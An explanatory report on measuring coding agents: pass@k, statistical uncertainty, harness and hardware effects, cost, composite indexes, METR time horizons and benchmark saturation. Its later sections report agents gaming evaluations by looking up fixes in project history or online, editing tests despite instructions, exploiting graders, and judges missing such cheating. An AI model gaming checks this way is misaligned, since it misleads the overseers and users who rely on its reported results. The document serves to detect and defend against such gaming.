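### Counting repeated attempts

The usual measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With several attempts per task, evaluators estimate it by averaging the results. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. A stricter measure requires every attempt to pass.

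Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks three times. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time and never solves the other 40. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 97% |
| Passed on all three attempts | 60% | 34% |

Agent B leads on pass@1 and pass@3, but Agent A leads when every attempt must pass. Jarmak (2026) advises in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* choosing the measure whose failures resemble those in actual use. A programmer who runs an agent three times and keeps a version that works should look at pass@3. A company that lets an agent change customers' records with nobody checking needs one that succeeds every time.

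Real agents fall between A and B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its pass@1 would be 50%, its pass@3 about 63%, and its rate of passing all three attempts about 38%.

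### How precise a pass rate is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work that an agent might do, and a different sample would give a different score. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its pass rate is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, that is about 3.5 percentage points. For 60% on 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.1, it is about 12 points, so the agent's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%. In late November, about five points separated first and second place on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

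Comparing two agents task by task gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them than treating their scores as independent, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the gap. Suppose one agent solves 400 of 500 tasks and another solves 390, a gap of two points. The first solves 30 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 20 that the first fails. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of about five points either way. Comparing the agents task by task cuts it to about 2.8 points, which is still too wide to show that the first agent is better.

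Repeated attempts reduce only part of this error. If $p_i$ is an agent's chance of solving task *i*, and it makes *k* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{k}\right]$$

The $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ term reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. The other term, an average over the tasks, reflects luck within each task, and only that term shrinks with more attempts. With GPT-5's mixture of results on 66 tasks, the margin would be about 12 points with one attempt per task, 10.3 with six, and 9.8 with unlimited attempts. Reducing it further would require more tasks.

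Repetition helps much more for measuring how an agent does on these particular tasks. In the same example, six attempts cut the margin from about 7 points to under 3. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

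No number of attempts corrects an overly strict test, which will reject the same correct solution six times out of six.

### The harness, the limits and the hardware

Changing the setup can move a score by more than these margins. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified evaluation in February 2026, it changed the harness, the environments and the token limits together, so the rise in scores can't be attributed to any one change. Epoch AI re-ran the key models and now hides older results from its default chart. The new limits are 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of repeated text that the provider has stored. Epoch AI has seen models reach them only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

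Epoch AI's use of 484 of the 500 tasks matters much less. At worst, a model that solves all 484 would fail the other 16, and its score on the full set would be 96.8% instead of 100%. But runs on the SWE-bench project's own leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16. GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard, 59.9%, would drop by only 0.1 points if the 16 were excluded.

The harness makes a much larger difference in the Center for AI Safety's work on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS ran three sizes of GPT-5.4, at the highest reasoning setting, in two harnesses and compared the results with OpenAI's:

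| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex adds about 4 points for the full model, but about 12 for mini and 15 for nano. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to use Codex's tools, and the smaller models adapt less well to a bare command line. Mini scores higher than nano in Terminus-2 but lower in Codex. Even in Codex, CAIS's scores are up to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. Run-to-run noise could explain a gap of that size, as could different hardware or time limits. CAIS gave each task 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes.

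Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) isolates the effect of hardware. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a system that enforced the memory limit less strictly.

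Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings, from this strict setup to no limit. Container errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by six points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks.

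One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science libraries, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics with Python's built-in tools and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore determines which approach works, and could change which of two AI models scores higher.

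The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 tasks. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the setups match. It tested mainly its own models, so other models may be more or less sensitive. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. The team ran the tasks with ample spare resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

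### What a solved task costs

Comparing the price of one attempt is misleading if one agent fails more often. A simple correction divides the average cost per attempt by the pass rate:

$$\text{cost per solved task}=\frac{\text{average cost per attempt}}{\text{pass rate}}$$

Cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the pass rate. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and passes half the time costs $2 per solved task, while one that costs $3 and passes 75% of the time costs $4. If a developer has to check every attempt, at $10 per check, the totals become $22 for the first agent and about $17 for the second. The formula also only works if another attempt can fix a failure, which isn't true for tasks the agent never solves.

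The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an attempt. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) compared four agents whose scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were statistically equal. The agents' median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token. Cost per accepted run also differed between some agents with equal pass rates on SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues caution that, within one harness, these differences mostly reflect prices and how much text a model writes.

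The price of a token depends on how much of the input the provider has cached, meaning stored from an earlier step and billed at a discount. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that the company combines token counts from its own runs with live measurements of how often each model's cache is used. These figures assume that the user pays per token. Many developers pay for a subscription instead, and supervising the agent adds to the cost, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* points out.

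The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to compare human and agent costs with one number, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an agent and a person cost the same for the same improvement, and the agent is cheaper at any budget below it. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated the human cost of a 1% speed-up at about $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model, but called this figure very uncertain. Six models then worked on the problem with up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

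### Composite indexes

A composite index averages several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis builds version 2.1 of its Coding Agent Index from three:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (code changes) | 132 | 0 if the patch fails a blocking criterion, otherwise 70% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (command-line work) | 66 | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (questions about code) | 124 | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

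Each agent attempts every task three times. Artificial Analysis averages the attempts at each task, then the tasks in each benchmark, then the three benchmarks with equal weights. Tasks in smaller benchmarks therefore count for more. One Terminal-Bench task counts for about half a point of the index, twice as much as a FrontierCode task, only because Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks.

The average can also hide large differences between agents. An agent with 60% on FrontierCode, 60% on Terminal-Bench and 30% on SWE-Atlas has an index of 50, and so does one with 40%, 45% and 65%. A team that mostly wants explanations of old code would be better served by the second agent, but the index doesn't show this. Epoch AI's general index has a similar problem. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164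 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Safety rules affect the coding index too. Some of its tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and providers often refuse such requests. If the provider's system caused the refusal, Artificial Analysis retries up to ten times. An attempt that still ends in a refusal scores zero. Some agents instead hand the task to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores that result as usual, so the score listed under one model can include another model's work.

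The index has had eight versions since May 2026. Its code-writing component has changed from a subset of SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE and then to FrontierCode, and Terminal-Bench has moved from version 2.0 to 4.1. In July, the SWE-Atlas component switched from partial credit to pass-or-fail scoring. A model's score can therefore fall between versions without the model getting worse.

### METR's time horizon

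METR's time horizon replaces the percentage with a length of time. METR first works out how long each task takes a person by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. For some tasks, METR uses experts' estimates instead.

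The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With *t* for the human time, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

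An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they solve. METR says that its human times probably overstate how long a professional who already knows the project would need, since it compares its testers to new hires or freelancers. Counting only successful attempts may instead make the times too short, because people who would have needed much longer may have given up. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the testers are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that the tasks are contrived. Errors in the human times matter less for comparing two agents on the same tasks than for the claim that an agent can do "a day's work".

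Both the horizons and their trend depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time of the leading models' horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. A model's horizon can also change depending on how METR treats runs in which the agent cheated.

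The estimates for the best models are imprecise because the suite has too few long tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite gave little evidence of where its ability ended. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

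Longer tasks take a lot of work to add, because timing a 40-hour task once takes a skilled person a full week, and a reliable average needs several people. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, and the one-week horizon also depends on how well METR estimated the human times.

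### When the best agents tie

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best agents. People usually conclude that the tasks have become too easy and build a harder version, which makes progress difficult to follow from one version to the next. Dong and colleagues looked at 57 reports that accompanied major model releases and found that only about a third of the agent results in each were comparable with results for the same company's previous flagship model.

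Some researchers argue that much of the saturation in benchmark scores comes from pass/fail scoring. On SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, the top ten agents were within 3.6 points of each other, and no two differed significantly, yet together they solved only 91% of the tasks. Errors in the tests were also larger than the gaps between agents. The strengthened tests from SWE-ABS rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random. The order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise, though the correction left a clearer leading group of five agents.

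Pass/fail scoring also ignores how far an agent exceeds the standard. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests with no perfect answer, such as planning the shortest delivery route. Under the benchmark's own graded score, the top ten models fall into three groups that differ significantly. Dong and colleagues instead passed every run that at least matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten ended up in one group, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant.

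Raising the passing threshold didn't solve the problem, because each threshold distinguishes agents only near one level of ability. When a pass required matching the contest winner, the newest models separated into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose measuring how good the result is. The agent's work must first pass a strict check, and work that fails scores zero. For the rest, let *J* be the quantity that matters, such as a program's running time, with a baseline value and a strong human reference value fixed on a stated date. The score for the task is

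$$s=\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and an expert's version takes 25. An agent that gets it down to 50 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. The score is logarithmic, so each halving of the time adds the same amount. Scores are capped at 3 so that no single task dominates the average. The reference values are fixed, so old and new versions can be compared on the same scale, and cost has a separate scale.

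To test the idea, Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose tests compute a number and then discard it. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail. On a task to speed up portfolio calculations, every run passed, but Opus 5 made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it about 1.3 times faster. Each model had only three attempts per task, so the differences on single tasks are more convincing than any overall ranking. A higher score also would not make an agent more useful to someone who doesn't need the extra speed.

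Graded scores do not help on every benchmark. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a number with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. On MLE-bench, the ordinary medal rule distinguished the best agents more clearly than the graded score did, because a few contests have extreme results. Most bug fixes have no natural quantity to improve, so for those benchmarks Dong and colleagues recommend using stricter tests, adding tasks or attempts, and grouping agents that are statistically tied instead of ranking them.

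## Known answers and cheating

Repeating runs and adding tasks make a score more precise, but they don't correct for an agent that already knows the solutions or passes tasks without doing the work. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's solutions are available to the agent. A model can learn them from its training data, or an agent can find them during the test, on the web or in the project's stored history. In reward hacking, an agent gets a good score by exploiting the grader or the setup. The two overlap because an agent that looks up the solution during a test is also exploiting the setup.

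### Solutions seen in training

The February 2026 OpenAI audit that found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also found signs that models had seen the solutions. In the task django-14725, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its reasoning mentioned that Django added such a parameter in a release "around 4.1 or 4.2".

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 could see the gold patch, its questions might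 have revealed the answer, so a second judge checked the strong cases for such leaks. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models recalled details of some tasks. The task django-11099 is to stop Django from accepting usernames that end in a line break. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. The task django-11451 is to stop Django from querying its database when a login request has no username. Given part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the condition that the developers had added.

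OpenAI describes the second answer as the exact gold patch, but the recalled code puts the condition too early, before Django checks whether the username arrived under another name, such as "email". This would break programs that log users in that way. The example from the astronomy library Astropy is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines and a comment word for word, but the gold patch only deletes those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so the model could have learned them without seeing the solution.

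Recall of some tasks also doesn't show how many points a model gained from memory, because memory adds a point only when the model would otherwise have failed. In the username example, the issue text that Gemini recalled already contains the corrected pattern, so an agent with no memory of the fix could copy it from the instruction. Recall matters more when a hidden test requires a name that the instruction doesn't give, such as edit_only. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but doesn't say by how much. If memory explained all 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it would account for 6.2 points on those tasks, and it could also have helped on ordinary ones.

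Comparing models' results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks gives a rough measure of how much memory helps. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for HumanEval and MBPP. Models' results on the problems most similar to their training data differed from those on the least similar ones by 32% to 62.5%. But common problems are probably easier too, so memory may explain only part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which models named the faulty file from the issue text alone. A programmer who knew Django well could sometimes do the same without having seen the fix.

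The same probe found fewer and less serious cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's Pro score with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic said in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Ganhotra objects that the companies kept reporting the scores. Readers would need a second score that excludes the flagged problems to know whether memorisation affected the results.

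### Answers found during the test

An agent can sometimes look up a fix instead of remembering it. NIST, the US government's standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. For example, an agent working on an old bug can sometimes read later changes to the project, which a programmer fixing the bug when it was new could not have seen.

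In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often a model retrieved the known fix. The work was done for Cursor, a company that sells coding tools. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It found that the model had retrieved the fix from the public web in 57% of attempts and from the project's stored history in 9%. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

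Jain then reran the benchmark without the history and with restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points.

These results suggest that Opus 4.8 often looked up answers it didn't need. Passes that involved a lookup made up about 55 points of its score (63% of 87.1), but blocking the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. If all the lost points came from those passes, the model could still solve about three-quarters of the tasks it had passed with a lookup. The drop may overstate how much looking up answers helped, because restricting the network also blocks legitimate sources such as documentation.

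Cursor has an interest in this result because it prefers its own private benchmark. But its own model had the largest drop on Pro, which makes the finding more credible. Cursor also used copies of the test environments from before the SWE-bench project removed future history from its own.

### Practising on similar tasks

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark can raise a score even if the model never sees the test questions. Nie and colleagues' small model, for example, improved sharply on DABstep after training on synthetic questions.

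A model can also practise using the harness. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tracks the largest model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 during training. Reinforcement learning, which used no tasks related to the benchmark, raised the score from 37.8% to 46.1%. The last stage of training, which included demonstrations in the Terminus-2 harness, raised it to 70.2%. Replies that the harness couldn't read fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11, and the model learned to wait when the terminal stalled instead of interrupting it repeatedly.

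This isn't cheating, and waiting for a slow program is a useful skill. But *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that unreadable replies reflect how well a model follows one harness's format, not whether it can solve the task. So a user who runs the model in another harness may see a gain smaller than 24 points.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent

Benchmark builders can reduce contamination in four main ways, though each leaves a gap.

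**Fresh tasks.** Collections such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench are continuously updated, and a model cannot have memorised fixes that are newer than its training data. Jiang and colleagues recommend these collections for testing the newest models, and fixed benchmarks for comparing methods. An agent may still be able to look up the solution to a fresh task, because the task's tests come from a finished fix that is usually public before the task exists.

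An agent can't look up a fix that nobody has published. For this reason, OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, such as those in GDPval, which experts in each field write and trained reviewers grade. Creating and grading tasks this way is expensive, and outsiders have to trust the owner's account of them. Testing a commercial model on private tasks usually also means sending them to the developer's servers, so the owner has to trust the developer not to train on them.

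Canary strings are unusual pieces of text that benchmark builders put in their files so that model developers can find those files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends strictly filtering out files that contain these strings and protecting published solutions with a password. Both measures depend on developers' cooperation, and they protect only the benchmark's own files. Django's code and release notes, for example, contain the same fixes without any canary string.

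*Multi-step SWE* (2026) cuts off public network access in 56 of its tasks, so the agent can reach only the model itself. Some other tasks draw on official test suites that anyone can download, so the graders also run altered versions whose expected results the agent has never seen. A closed network stops an agent from looking up answers but not from recalling them from training. It also makes the work less realistic, because programmers normally read documentation online.

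Closing every route to an answer can take several repairs. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task at Scale AI so that agents could no longer read a hidden test in the project's history. The original lookup then failed, but in one of seven new attempts an agent found another copy of the test in the environment. The paper therefore recommends running new agents on a repaired task to look for other routes and to check that agents can still solve it without cheating.

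Some model developers now fix leaks in benchmarks themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks it used let agents find solutions in the stored history or on the web. The developers removed the history leaks before running their models and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. They checked the runs afterwards and found no significant cheating.

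### How often agents take shortcuts

An agent can also take shortcuts without finding the reference solution. It may change the tests, write code that works only for the tested cases, interfere with the scoring software, or copy an expected result that the setup exposes by mistake. These shortcuts may leave the user's problem unsolved.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30.4% of its attempts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. One possible reason is that agents on RE-Bench could see how the scoring worked.

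Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks. Language models read each transcript and classed the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation. A violation required evidence of a specific shortcut, of intent, and of an effect on the grade. Without that evidence, a bad pass counted only as unearned, for example when an agent made unsupported claims that the grader happened to accept. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, most violations involved reading the fix in the project's history:

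| Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it cheated, so the table doesn't show the share of attempts that involved cheating. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. That explains little of the fall for Fable 5.1, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed. But Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to the web and the project history, and they don't attribute the fall to better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's 0% could be partly due to having fewer opportunities to cheat.

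The classification also involves judgement. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 87% of them. Because both used the same label for most attempts, chance alone would produce about 83% agreement, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. One was consistently stricter than the other.

Rates on other benchmarks were much lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations in 12.8% of passed tasks and Fable 5 in 1.5%. *K2-Horizon* audited its largest model on the same benchmark and flagged 24 of 500 passes, or 4.8%, all on 10 of the 89 tasks. Counting the flagged passes as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one flagged attempt, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then found the task's published solution online. It carried out the recovery itself, but needed the published files to do so.

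### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Audits of ordinary tasks depend on a judge's reading of the transcript. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this by making honest success impossible, so any pass must involve a shortcut. They altered tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result to contradict the instruction. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any that were wrong.

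GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The 54% is clearer evidence of cheating than the 76%, because no reasonable reading of an issue allows two contradictory tests to pass. SWE-bench issues can be vague, so an agent on a one-off task might take the single odd test as a sign of what the maintainers wanted.

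These rates don't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats on the real SWE-bench, because the agents could see and edit the tests, which standard SWE-bench hides, and had up to ten submissions with feedback on failures. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, but the agents also lost some of their honest performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but other shortcuts remained.

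The instructions also made a large difference. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and on 1% under the strictest one. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised the rate from 54% to 66%. Letting the agent hand a faulty task to a person, an option that pass-or-fail benchmarks lack, cut GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench from 54% to 9% but barely changed Claude Opus 4.1's.

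Because every pass is a known case of cheating, ImpossibleBench can also measure how many cases a judge misses. Language-model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is more complex. This fits with *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which found that a model judge is highly effective in unambiguous cases. *EvilGenie* also found that additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Audits of large software tasks probably miss some cheating, so a low reported rate can mean either that an agent rarely cheated or that the judge missed the cheating.

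### What happens to a flagged pass

Artificial Analysis checks for cheating in two of the three benchmarks in its coding-agent index and gives flagged attempts a score of zero. On FrontierCode, a program looks for signs that the agent accessed the original fix. Clear cases score zero immediately, and a model judge reviews less certain ones that would otherwise pass. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full transcript of every passing attempt, along with the tests and the reference solution.

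The Terminal-Bench judge considers what the agent obtained, not whether it went online. Agents may install software and read documentation. An agent keeps its pass if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself, but it scores zero if it copies the expected answer, even if it also did real work. The published cheating rate is the share of all attempts that passed and then lost their score, so it leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the rates across the two benchmarks because the checks differ.

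Scoring a task as zero when the agent cheats is sensible, because otherwise cheating would raise an agent's score. But a zero can understate an agent's ability. In Jain's results, for example, Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the tasks for which it looked up the fix. The score that reflects an agent's true ability usually lies between its score with every flagged pass counted and its score with none counted. When an agent cheats often, that range can be too wide to be useful.

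### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three results

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. The detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
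| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its pass rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 60% if METR leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which the pass rate crosses 50%, so these tasks are beyond the agent's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

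None of the three rules gives a clean measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for work the agent may not have done. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that leaving the attempts out discards data from some of the most informative tasks. That is why the confidence interval for the middle estimate is so wide.

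The rule also affects how the model compares with others. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both, but METR considered its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, and both of the higher estimates exceed that. R&D World reported that METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Readers of a leaderboard that listed only one of them would not see that it depended on the choice of rule.

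### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the tool. The director doesn't know that the model may have seen some of the solutions, or that some tests check for things the tasks never mention. Under Ganhotra's proposal, the publisher would report the following with the score:

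- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- the details that the tests require but the instructions leave out
- what the publisher did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had built or checked the tasks.

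Parts of this already exist. The *K2-Horizon* report gives its score before and after the audit, names the judge and describes the kinds of cheating it found. Luo and colleagues suggest reporting the share of unearned passes next to every score. But Ganhotra's list doesn't include a rule for counting cheating attempts, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result is a good reason to add one.

A detailed audit trail could also make contamination worse, because a list of every unstated requirement would reveal part of the answers. To warn readers that the pylint task in Verified requires a function called get_annotation, for example, an auditor has to publish the one detail that a solver couldn't work out from the issue. Once that note is online, developers may train models on it, and agents with internet access can find it.

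The objection that labeling faulty tasks would help agents cheat is fairly weak for Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, because their tests and gold patches are already public. Labels would add some risk by pointing straight to the unstated details, but they would also let anyone recalculate old scores on the sound tasks. The risk is greater for held-out and private tasks. Their owners could publish the number of faulty tasks of each kind and the scores with and without them, then release the task-by-task labels when they retire the benchmark. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the owner's counts, unless an independent auditor had access to the tasks.

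## How these tasks differ from open research

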